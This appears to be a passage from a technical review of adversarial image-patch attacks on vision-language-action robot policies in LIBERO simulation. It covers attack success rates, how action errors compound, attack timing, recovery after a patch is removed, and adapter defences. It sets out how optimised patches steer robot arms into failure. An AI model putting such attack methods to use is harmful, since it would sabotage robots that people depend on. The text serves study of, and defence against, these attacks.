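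Numbers like c can be large. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on 1,506 altered LIBERO tasks, with one rollout per task. In one comparison with the camera moved, the new policy solved 31 tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline solved 28 that the new policy failed. Their totals differ by only three tasks, but their outcomes differ on 59. With one rollout per task, some of those 59 differences could be due to chance, especially for policies that start each action chunk from random noise. Running the clean condition twice from the same starting states would show how many outcomes change without any attack.

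### The cost in policy queries

With five actions per query, the step limits allow the following number of queries:

| Suite | Step limit | Queries per rollout | Queries for 500 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 44 | 22,000 |
| Object | 280 | 56 | 28,000 |
| Goal | 300 | 60 | 30,000 |
| Long | 520 | 104 | 52,000 |
| All four | | | 132,000 |

One condition therefore needs at most 132,000 queries, while 1,000 image pairs need 2,000. With 132,000 queries, a researcher could test 66,000 image pairs. Successful rollouts stop early, so the clean condition uses fewer queries than an attack that makes every rollout fail, which uses all 132,000.

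A useful experiment has at least three conditions (clean, random patch and optimised patch), which brings the maximum to 396,000 queries. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds, as Xu and colleagues did, raises that to almost 1.2 million. A policy that outputs a single action per query, such as the original OpenVLA, needs five times as many. These figures exclude the computation the simulator needs for physics and rendering.

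These estimates are for an attacker who prepares one patch in advance. Some attacks instead compute a new alteration for every image. FreezeVLA used 100 optimisation steps per image, and at that rate a single condition could require 13.2 million optimisation steps in addition to the ordinary queries. That may be one reason FreezeVLA tested its attack on single frames.

### How precise are 500 rollouts?

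If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of a success rate p over n of them is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% success over 500 rollouts, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 4.4 points in each direction. At 95% success, the standard error falls to about one point. For a single task with 50 rollouts and 50% success, it is 7.1 points, so results for individual tasks are rather noisy.

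The 500 rollouts come from only ten tasks. All 50 rollouts of a task share the same objects and instruction, and nearly the same layout. If the policy has never learned to grasp a certain bottle, it will probably fail from all 50 starting states, so the 49 failures after the first add little information.

For the score on exactly these ten tasks, 2.2 points is a fair estimate of the standard error and, if anything, slightly too large. Most papers draw conclusions about tasks of this kind in general, and then the number of tasks matters far more. A standard correction divides the number of rollouts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rollouts per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a task. With 50 rollouts per task and a ρ of 0.1, 500 rollouts provide as much evidence as 85 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 5.4 points. If the policy either always succeeded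 or always failed on each task, there would be only ten independent results and the standard error would be 15.8 points.

The margins in published tables usually leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues report the variation between three seeds, which is often below one point and is exactly zero for a 2.0% clean failure rate. Those margins show that the same tasks give similar results when repeated, but not how results would differ on ten other tasks. Testing more starting states per task would barely help to estimate that difference.

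### High scores and small changes

With most recent policies above 90% on clean LIBERO rollouts, several groups have looked at how much of that success survives when the scene changes without any attacker. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things: the object layout, the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. These are the success rates of three policies under some of the changes:

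| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |

The camera can end up at twice its original distance or swing around the scene within a cone of up to 75 degrees, so it is debatable whether Fei and colleagues should call the camera changes modest. Even so, the changes revealed quite different weaknesses in the three policies, which had performed almost equally well on the original tasks.

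Some of the success on LIBERO doesn't depend on the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO-Object and fell sharply only on LIBERO-Long. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the policies tended to go for the original object, and success fell to nearly zero. A policy that ignores its instruction will therefore look robust to attacks that change the instruction's wording.

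*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) goes further and attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation of the training data. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the standard LIBERO-PRO protocol, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself and runs 200 rollouts for each change in each suite. The blank instructions and MINERVA's score are both consistent with memorisation, since a policy can do well if it identifies which of a few familiar tasks it has been given.

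Memorisation explains the results of newer policies less well. The final version of LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks, of which OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.6% in 2025. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8% for a new policy, against 98.2% on the original tasks, and 96.2% when the arm starts in a different position. A policy that only replayed memorised movements could hardly succeed so often from a new starting position. The drop of about ten points between the original and altered tasks is still large compared with the differences between leading policies on the original tasks.

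Sawada and Kasahara tested 400 combinations of a task and a starting state, applying six kinds of disturbance one at a time and then all six at once with the same settings. The clearest case is OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity. In 13.5% of the combinations, it succeeded under each disturbance alone but failed under all six together. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded under all six. These effects nearly cancel, so the success rates differ by only a quarter of a percentage point even though more than a quarter of the outcomes changed. A patch test could hide the same kind of change if it reported only the average success rate with and without a moved camera.

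The policy VLA-JEPA had the largest share of changed outcomes, 34.5%. Its success rate with all six disturbances at once was 11 points lower than the share of cases in which it had succeeded under each one separately. Sawada and Kasahara resampled whole tasks to calculate an interval for this difference, which ran from 2.75 to 19.5 points. Treating the 400 cases as independent would have given roughly 5 to 17 points, so correlation within tasks noticeably widens the interval even with 40 tasks and ten starting states each.

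VLA-JEPA's output is also partly random, so some of its outcomes would have changed in a plain repeat. Sawada and Kasahara reran the policies of this kind with new random seeds and found similar rates, but the rates could be similar even if different rollouts failed each time. The OpenVLA-OFT result is more convincing here because that policy has no random element of its own.

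## Why can equal action errors end differently?

In a rollout, an action error changes the next image the policy receives. The policy might then correct the error, or repeat it because the patch is still in view, so the errors add up. Or it might receive an image unlike anything in its training data, where its output is unreliable even without an attack.

Robotics researchers call this last problem distribution shift, or covariate shift. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, describe how it affects policies that learn by copying demonstrations (behaviour cloning). The demonstrations are nearly perfect, so a small error can take the robot to states they barely cover. The policy's predictions get worse there, which takes the robot further off course. To counter this, Park and Lee slightly alter the robot's recorded position during training but keep the later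 part of the demonstrated movement as the target, so the policy learns to rejoin it. This improved average success on 51 simulated tasks with no attacker. An attacker can deliberately set off the same process and keep attacking while the policy tries to recover.

### Half a centimetre per step

Suppose a gripper has to be directly above a bowl, and e(t) is its sideways error in centimetres after t steps. At each step, the policy removes a share k of the error and the attack adds a push b(t):

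e(t + 1) = (1 − k) e(t) + b(t)

Every push is 0.5 cm, and the gripper can grasp the bowl if it is within 1 cm of the right position. The error in the table starts at zero.

| Push | Correction k | Error after 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating left and right | 0.2 | 0.42 cm | 0.25 cm | 0.28 cm |
| Always to the left | 0.2 | 1.22 cm | 2.23 cm | 2.50 cm |
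| Always to the left | 0 | 1.50 cm | 5.00 cm | 25.00 cm |

With a constant push, the error grows until the correction equals the push, which happens at 2.5 cm (0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5). With an alternating push, the error eventually swings about 0.28 cm to either side. Without correction, the constant push adds up to 25 cm. Only the alternating push is harmless, but an image pair would give the same magnitude, 0.5 cm, in all three cases.

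If the frames were consecutive, recording the direction of each deviation would distinguish the alternating push from the constant ones. It would still not distinguish the second row from the third, because they differ only in how the policy responds once the gripper is off course.

k can also be negative, if the policy reacts to an unfamiliar image by steering further away. With k = −0.1, the constant push passes 25 cm after 19 steps instead of 50. A real arm would hit something or reach its limits long before the formula's larger values, but the direction of an error matters on real policies too: Wu and colleagues found that a patch left OpenVLA-OFT in states that were harder to recover from than errors of the same size in random directions did.

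### Longer tasks

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic result on how errors grow with the length of a task, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy π picks a different action from the expert π*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

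J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The policy has T chances to make a mistake, each with an average probability of ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps, so the expected cost can grow as fast as T². At the usual step limits, T is 2.4 times as large for LIBERO-Long as for LIBERO-Spatial, so T² is 5.6 times as large. This growth rate is an upper limit, and many tasks stay well below it, but Ross and colleagues point out that the cost does grow quadratically in some problems.

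The result assumes nothing about how the policy behaves away from the expert's states. With two further conditions, the growth becomes linear:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant. But if a wrong action can knock the bowl off the table, u can be as large as T, and the limit is quadratic again.

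So errors grow linearly only if mistakes can be corrected and the policy still acts correctly after making them. Demonstrations alone rarely teach a policy to act correctly after a mistake. Ross and colleagues propose a training method for this, DAgger, in the same paper. The learner acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and these examples are added to the training data.

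### When actions are continuous

Ross and colleagues count each action as right or wrong, which makes sense when the choice is between a few buttons in a video game. But a robot arm that was always a hundredth of a millimetre off would be wrong at every step, so ε would equal 1 and the limit would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this point formally. With n examples, a learner can approximate certain simple functions to within about 1/n and still be expected to miss the exact value every time. OpenVLA's 256 options per component make exact matches possible, but rounding to the nearest option introduces an error, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that such errors can compound.

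Their main theorem is more pessimistic than the quadratic limit. They assume a physical system that is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, and an expert who keeps it stable. Even then, they prove that some tasks exist on which the execution error of any smooth, memoryless imitator grows at least in proportion to

1.05^H × (error achievable on the demonstrations)

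up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The factor is about 11 for 50 steps and about 130 for 100.

Their proof uses pairs of systems that a learner can't tell apart using only the demonstrations. Each system has its own expert, and the corrections that steady one system destabilise the other. A policy can therefore match the demonstrations closely and still respond to errors in the wrong way, much like a negative k. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random commands or no commands produced larger errors at first than the trained policies did, but later did better than all the trained policies because their errors didn't accumulate.

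The theorem covers tasks constructed to be difficult, so it doesn't predict exponential growth on LIBERO. The same paper shows that such growth can't occur if the policy and the physical system are stable together. The execution error is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. That constant includes the factor 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of a disturbance that remains after each step. In the bowl example, ρ is 0.8, so the factor is 5, and five times the 0.5 cm push gives the 2.5 cm in the table.

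### Errors that an attacker chooses

Action error averaged over demonstrated states reflects a policy's ordinary mistakes, which happen at different times and partly cancel out. An attacker can instead look for the moment and direction that make an error most damaging.

An attacked policy is mathematically still a policy, so the quadratic limit holds if ε includes the errors that the attack causes. But if the attack causes exactly one wrong action in a 100-step task, ε is 1/100 and T²ε is 100, which equals the total loss if every step fails. The same is true for any T, so a single wrong action per rollout makes the limit uninformative, whether it happens in free air or just as the fingers close on the bowl.

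Stability gives a more useful limit because Simchowitz and colleagues define it for every possible sequence of disturbances. If no push exceeds 0.5 cm and 80% of the error remains after each step, the gripper can't be more than 2.5 cm off, even if an attacker chooses the pushes. To apply this limit to an attack, a researcher would need the largest deviation, instead of the average, across all the states the attacked robot can reach.

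A researcher would also have to check that the attack leaves the policy's corrections intact. A hypothetical patch could make the policy ignore small sideways errors, reducing k from 0.2 to 0, without pushing the gripper off course. On a recorded frame with the gripper exactly on course, the clean and attacked outputs would be identical, so the action deviation would be zero. In a rollout, however, the policy's own small errors would accumulate uncorrected. To detect this patch with image pairs, the researcher would need recordings in which the gripper is off course.

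### One kind of attack, three tasks

An error of 2.5 cm ruins the grasp if the tolerance is 1 cm and does no harm if it is 3 cm. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) illustrate this best in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, where they attacked five kinds of behaviour-cloning policy in simulation. These policies are much smaller than VLAs and receive no written instruction. For each policy and task, they optimised one fixed pattern in advance and added it to every image from both cameras. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 16/256, or about 6% of its range.

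In Lift, the arm raises a cube above a certain height. In Can, it moves a soda can into a smaller bin, and in Square it fits a square nut over a rod. The table gives success rates without and with the attack, each from 150 rollouts.

| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| IBC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
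| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Diffusion Policy allows the cleanest comparison, because it did almost equally well on all three tasks without the attack. Under attack it still lifted the cube in 47% of rollouts, but it almost never completed the other two tasks. Random noise with the same pixel limit had practically no effect. The 47% is imprecise, though, because the standard deviation across three seeds was 34 percentage points.

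Kalra and colleagues attribute the difference to Lift's larger margin of error. This is plausible, since a cube held slightly off-centre still rises, while a nut slightly off-centre doesn't go over the rod. But they limited how much the image could change and didn't report how much the actions changed as a result. Each task also has its own trained policies and optimised patterns, so the action errors may have been larger in Can and Square.

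Their transfer results suggest that tolerance alone doesn't decide the outcome. When they attacked Diffusion Policy with patterns made for Vanilla BC, the policy still succeeded in 100% of rollouts on Lift, 31% on Can and 93% on Square. With patterns made for VQ-BET, it succeeded in 100%, 50% and 87%. If tolerance alone decided the outcome, Square should have had the lowest success rate, because it requires the greatest precision. Perhaps the borrowed patterns changed the policy's actions less on Square than on Can. Measuring the action deviation on all three tasks would show whether they did.

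The IBC row also needs care. Kalra and colleagues write that the attack cut success on Can and Square by over 90% for all algorithms, but IBC hardly ever completed those tasks even without the attack, so its success rate could barely fall.

### Longer chunks

*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a drift of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 actions, before the policy gets a new image.

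The bowl example can include chunks too. Suppose the policy plans the same corrections as before, but only for the error visible when the chunk begins. If the arm executes h actions per chunk, a constant push of 0.5 cm gives

error at the next image = 0.8^h × (error at this image) + 0.5h

The error settles at 2.5 cm with h = 1, as before, at 3.7 cm with h = 5, and at 5.6 cm with h = 10. An alternating push cancels out within any chunk of even length.

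Without an attacker, executing more of each chunk can help, as it did for π0 on LIBERO-Long, but *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that success first rises and then falls as the arm executes more. *When to Switch* (2026) tested a method for extending chunks on VLABench, another simulated benchmark. Average success with this method was 30.5% when the arm executed five actions at a time, 34.4% at ten and 33.0% at twenty. At forty, it was slightly below the 24.6% of the unmodified policy, which executed five.

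Success rates can fall steeply when a policy receives new images less often. In *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the baseline policy completed 75.9% of LIBERO rollouts when it received a new image after every action, 71.0% after every 25 actions and 53.9% after every 50. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a drop from 98.6% to 64.4% on LIBERO-Spatial as the chunk size increased.

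In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why longer chunks can help. If a policy responds wrongly to its own errors, it can make them worse each time it receives a new image. They prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the physical system is stable without feedback from the policy. The arm has to execute the long chunk, because predicting many actions and executing only the first doesn't help. On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success.

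Zhang and colleagues call chunking "not a silver bullet", because it depends on this stability. They argue that robot arms often have it, since a low-level controller keeps the hand close to the commanded position. The controller does this best when each command specifies a position. Many VLAs instead command a displacement, such as "one centimetre left", and an error in one displacement shifts the arm's position until the policy corrects it, so it is doubtful whether the theorem covers those VLAs. The theorem also concerns the policy's own errors, whereas an attacked image may make every action in a chunk wrong.

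Executing more actions per chunk could make a brief attack either more or less harmful. At 20 actions per second, a policy that executes 50 actions per chunk takes a new image every 2.5 seconds. A patch visible for one second at a random time has a 40% chance of appearing in an image, but if it does, it can affect the next 2.5 seconds of movement. A policy that executes five actions per chunk would receive about four patched images in that second and then start to recover within a quarter of a second of the patch disappearing.

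Chunks also make action deviation harder to measure. For π0 in LIBERO, an average over the whole chunk consists mostly of actions the arm never executes. Li and colleagues found that their attack shifted some parts of a chunk and some action components much more than others, concentrating on the hand's position and the gripper command. The attack cut one policy's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. A deviation score should therefore cover only the actions the arm executes and list the gripper separately.

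### Early and late attacks

In the bowl example, ten constant pushes with k = 0.2 produce an error of 2.23 cm. If they come at the start of the movement, the policy needs four undisturbed steps to get back within the 1 cm tolerance. If they come immediately before the grasp, the gripper misses.

Two papers on attacks assume that later perturbations affect the outcome more. *ANNIE* (2025) states that changing the outcome takes stronger perturbations early in a movement. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides a task into rough positioning, the main manipulation and precise final control, and gives later steps more weight when optimising the attack. Both use the idea as a premise for designing an attack, so neither statement is evidence for it. The idea also has obvious exceptions. An early push that tips the bowl over leaves the gripper with nothing to grasp, even though plenty of time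 remains, and a push after the gripper has let go of the bowl may have no effect.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to bear on timing. (This is a different team from the one that measured NAD.) Their attacker observes the first K frames of a rollout, prepares a patch from them, and shows it in all later frames. They define attack success as the share of episodes that fail under attack.

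| Suite | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 33.4% | 70.4% | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| Object | 83.2% | 86.4% | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| Goal | 47.0% | 60.2% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Long | 71.0% | 73.8% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

Attacks that started later mostly succeeded more often. A larger K also gives the attacker more frames to fit the patch to, which probably explains most of the increase, so the results don't show that a late start is itself more harmful. Between K = 30 and K = 40, success fell by 1 to 1.5 points in three of the four suites. The shorter time left for the attack could have caused this drop, but with 1,000 rollouts per suite, chance could explain it just as well. Even K = 40 is only two seconds into a rollout that can last 11 seconds or more.

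To isolate the effect of timing, Wang and colleagues would have to keep the patch fixed and show it for the same number of steps during reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. They could then compare failure rates from the same starting states. They could also compare the action deviation in each stage, because the patch may change the policy's output more in some stages than in others.

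## Does the damage last after the attack stops?

In most closed-loop tests, the patch stays in view until the rollout ends. If the rollout fails, the policy may have failed because it was still receiving altered images, or because its earlier mistakes had left the robot in a state from which it couldn't finish the task. The difference matters to a defender because the policy could still finish after the patch is removed at any point if only the altered images matter, but removal may be too late if the robot's state matters too.

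Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the patch partway through a rollout and letting the same policy continue. This measures recoverability, the chance that the policy still completes the task from a given state once the attack is gone:

Q(s, H) = probability that the task succeeds within H more steps, starting from state s without the patch

A temporary disturbance can do lasting harm even without an attacker. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a number of steps, released it, and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task. A patch might therefore do no more lasting harm than any other disturbance of the same size and length. To test this, Wu and colleagues added matched controls, which the joint-locking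 experiment did not have.

### Removing the patch partway

Wu and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal, using the patch attack of Xu and colleagues. Each suite had 100 episodes, where an episode is one starting state that they ran under every condition. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy with the patch in both camera views.
2. Find the onset, the point from which the patch changes the policy's output clearly more than a random patch does.
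3. Save the state at the onset and again one, two and five chunks later. Five chunks of eight actions last two seconds.
4. Load each saved state, remove the patch, and let the same policy use the steps that remain.

The count starts at the onset, which can come some time after the patch appears. On LIBERO-Goal, the median onset was step 10, the first boundary the researchers checked. On LIBERO-Long it was step 58, so the patch had typically been in view for more than two seconds before the count began.

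### The four controls

In the clean condition, the policy runs without a patch to the same boundary and then continues. OpenVLA-OFT is deterministic, so this repeats an ordinary clean rollout. Every clean continuation succeeded, so the comparison covers only episodes that the unattacked policy completes.

**Random patch.** The patch has the same size and position but random content.

**Same error size.** There is no patch. Instead, the researchers add an error to the policy's own actions, in a new random direction at each chunk boundary:

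error = ρ × u / m(u)

Here u is the random direction, m(u) is the mean absolute value of its components, and ρ is the action deviation the real patch caused at the same boundary of the attacked rollout. If the patch shifted the action by 0.1 on average, the added error also averages 0.1.

**Same size, fixed direction.** The researchers calculate the error in the same way but draw its direction only once per episode. This imitates an attack that keeps pushing the same way, as in the bowl example.

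All conditions have the same number of steps left after the boundary, so a shorter remaining time can't explain a difference between them.

### How many episodes recovered

The table gives the share of episodes that the policy completed after the disturbance ended. The clean control is at 100% in every row.

| Suite and chunks after onset | Attack patch | Same size, fixed direction | Same size, changing direction | Random patch | Episodes |
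|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 0 | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 77 |
| Long, 1 | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75 |
| Long, 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 74 |
| Long, 5 | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 69 |
| Goal, 0 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 93 |
| Goal, 1 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 92 |
| Goal, 2 | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 92 |
| Goal, 5 | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 89 |

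After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, the policy recovered in 25 of 69 episodes with the attack patch, in 62 with errors of the same size, and in 60 when those errors also had a fixed direction. The recovery rate was 50.7 percentage points lower with the attack than with the fixed-direction errors (95% interval 37.7 to 62.3). On LIBERO-Goal, the difference was 46.1 points.

Wu and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling episodes within each task, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. However, the gap is positive on all ten LIBERO-Long tasks and nine of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, and zero on the remaining one, so it isn't limited to a few unusual tasks.

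Keeping the patch in view for the whole rollout cut success from 91.0% to 9.0% on LIBERO-Long, a drop of 82 points with an interval from 74 to 90, and from 94.0% to 20.0% on LIBERO-Goal. With a random patch, success was 80.0% on LIBERO-Long and 95.0% on LIBERO-Goal. These figures cover all 100 episodes, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but removing the patch two seconds after the onset appears to save some tasks and to come too late for most.

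On LIBERO-Long, the recovery rate under attack was already lower at onset, presumably because smaller deviations had been moving the arm before the patch's effect crossed the threshold. "Five chunks after onset" therefore understates how long the patch had been acting on that suite.

### What error size and direction leave unexplained

Error size and persistent direction together account for only a small part of the damage. After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, a fixed-direction error of matching size caused a drop of 13 points from the clean control, while the patch caused a drop of 64. On LIBERO-Goal, the drops were 15 and 61 points.

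An error in a fixed direction caused only two more failed episodes on LIBERO-Long and seven more on LIBERO-Goal than an error whose direction kept changing. This difference is surprisingly small, since a constant push did far more harm than an alternating one in the bowl example. OpenVLA-OFT therefore seems to correct a constant push in a random direction fairly well.

The attack's own errors tend to keep their direction. Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between deviations at neighbouring boundaries, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.813 on LIBERO-Long and 0.699 on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 0.370 and 0.241 for a random patch. But the errors in the fixed-direction control all point the same way by design, and the policy recovered from them far more often than from the attack.

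Wu and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the rest of the gap. One possible cause is that a random direction spreads the error over the whole action, whereas an attack can concentrate it on components such as the gripper and the height of the hand. The same kind of disturbance can have very different effects depending on where it occurs. In experiments by Jo and colleagues, the VLA π0.5 completed 86.9% of LIBERO rollouts with one joint locked throughout and 37.5% with another.

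The patch's effect can also depend on what the robot is doing, whereas the direction of the control's errors can't. The researchers matched the error size before the simulator limited actions to the permitted range, so the control robots may have executed somewhat smaller errors than intended, especially when the clean action was already near a limit.

A further control could separate some of these explanations. The researchers could record the attack's deviations in one episode and add them to the clean actions of another. The deviations would keep their size, order and distribution over the components, but would no longer respond to the robot's state. If recovery were still around 36%, the mix of components would be the likely cause.

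### Every failure was a timeout

Every failed continuation ended because the policy ran out of steps. No object left the workspace in any condition. On LIBERO-Long, the robot touched something for an average of 8.9 steps in the attack condition, 3.9 with the random patch and 0.5 in the clean control. On LIBERO-Goal, the robot hardly touched anything in any condition, yet recovery fell almost as far as on LIBERO-Long.

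Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly reduced the policy's ability to finish in time and did not change the scene irreversibly. The LIBERO-Goal results support this, because the arm touched almost nothing and so can't have displaced much. The evidence is weaker for LIBERO-Long, because a bowl lying upside down on the table is still in the workspace, and a policy that can't turn it over will run out of steps.

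Lost time alone is unlikely to explain the failures. Five chunks take up 40 of the 520 steps that LIBERO-Long usually allows, and the control robots spent the same 40 steps under disturbance. Giving the failed continuations another few hundred steps would show whether the policy was slow or stuck.

There is less evidence for other models. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on the original OpenVLA, but only with the random patch as a control. After five chunks on LIBERO-Long, 3.0% of episodes recovered from the attack and 42.4% from the random patch, a gap of 39.4 points (interval 24.2 to 57.6). The comparison uses 33 episodes, since OpenVLA completes only 54.2% of these tasks even without a patch. The two models also share a backbone. All of these results come from one family of patches, inserted into simulated camera images in two suites.

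### Why a saved LIBERO state may not resume correctly

The comparison works only if a resumed rollout continues exactly as the original would have done. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard snapshot doesn't ensure this, because it omits three things:

- **The gripper controller's internal command.** Without it, the first action after resuming can change by 0.148. That is roughly 20 times the gap between neighbouring options in the original OpenVLA.
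- **The observation at the moment of saving.** The policy may otherwise begin with a different image or robot reading from the one it received in the original rollout.
- **Variables that control where fixtures stand and how they look.** Without them, individual pixels can differ by up to 198 out of 255, even though the saved physics is identical.

Anyone who resumes LIBERO rollouts partway through a task could mistake these differences for the effect of an attack or a defence. For instance, a wrong gripper command could loosen the arm's hold on a bowl it was carrying. Such errors might also affect some conditions more than others, because attacked and clean robots often have their grippers in different positions.

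The researchers saved the missing quantities along with the snapshot and gave the policy the stored observation for its first query. They then checked each saved state by resuming it with the same inputs and random state. The actions, final step and outcome had to match the original rollout. Each check requires running only the rest of one rollout, without an attack.

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well policies recover from mid-task states, without an attacker. It reaches each state by replaying all the earlier actions from the start instead of using snapshots. It accepts a replay if the hand and the objects end up within 2 mm of their original positions and the images are nearly identical. This standard is reasonable for comparing how well policies recover, but not for attributing small differences in the outcome to a patch.

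The software around a model can cause similar trouble. OpenVLA-OFT needs a modified version of a standard software library, but the modified and ordinary versions have the same version number. Wu and colleagues therefore reproduced the model's published clean results before starting the attacks.

### What a few seconds of delay cost

The recovery table shows that intervention quickly becomes less effective. When the patch is removed after one chunk (0.4 seconds), the policy recovers in 70.7% of LIBERO-Long episodes and 93.5% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. When it is removed after two seconds, the rates drop to 36.2% and 39.3%.

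A defender can't always remove the patch, so Wu and colleagues also trained the policy to work with it in view. They added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, and trained it on patched images to output what the original policy would output on clean ones. The training states came from attacked rollouts, and the researchers kept only those from which the original policy succeeded without the patch and failed with it (151 of 303 on LIBERO-Long and 198 of 348 on LIBERO-Goal).

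For the test, they used patches that they had not used in training and switched the adapter on one or five chunks after the onset. The table shows how often the policy then completed the task:

| Training | Long, 1 chunk | Long, 5 chunks | Goal, 1 chunk | Goal, 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary image changes | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Patches on clean expert images | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
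| Attacked states, shortest duration only | 41.0% | 21.8% | 84.5% | 40.5% |
| Attacked states, three durations | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Waiting until the fifth chunk roughly halved the success of every method that worked at all, and this mattered much more than the choice among those methods. Training on states from attacked rollouts was no better than adding patches to ordinary expert images, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it was. This is a little surprising, because the adapter has to act in attacked states.

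The tests used only 26 episodes on LIBERO-Long and 28 on LIBERO-Goal, so one episode changes the result by almost four percentage points. They also included only states from which the original policy can recover, and the researchers chose the activation time. A real defender would have to notice the attack first, and the time this takes is part of the delay.

### Larger shifts in failed rollouts

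The size of an action deviation still gives some information about failure. Li and colleagues developed BadWAM, an attack on world-action models (WAMs), which learn to predict both how the scene will change and which actions to take. They compared clean and attacked outputs at each replanning step of attacked rollouts and found that failed rollouts accumulated substantially larger action shifts than successful ones.

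In one example, the attacked robot first moves towards the right objects. It then drifts off course, knocks over nearby objects and fails to grasp the second object it needs. A rollout can fail this way even if no single action looks disastrous.

Failed rollouts run until the step limit, so they have more time to accumulate deviations, and totals are comparable only at the same replanning step. Failure may also increase the shift, as well as result from it. Once the robot has knocked something over, the images are unfamiliar to the policy, and the same alteration may shift its output more than before.

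Li and colleagues also varied the size of the action shift directly, using RoboTwin, a suite of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They gave the attack an increasingly strong incentive to leave the model's predicted future unchanged, which reduced the action shift to 71% of its original size. Task success under attack stayed between 84.2% and 88.3%, with no clear trend, compared with 94.2% without an attack. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a moderately smaller shift makes this attack less harmful, although each figure comes from only 120 rollouts, so chance could hide a difference of several points.

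How much of the damage comes from optimising the alteration also depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues ran random noise with the same pixel limit on two of their models. One of them, the joint WAM, predicts the future and the actions together, while the IDM WAM predicts the future first and derives the actions from it. These are their success rates on LIBERO:

| Policy | Clean | Random noise | BadWAM | Attack with access to gradients |
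|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint WAM | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| IDM WAM | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

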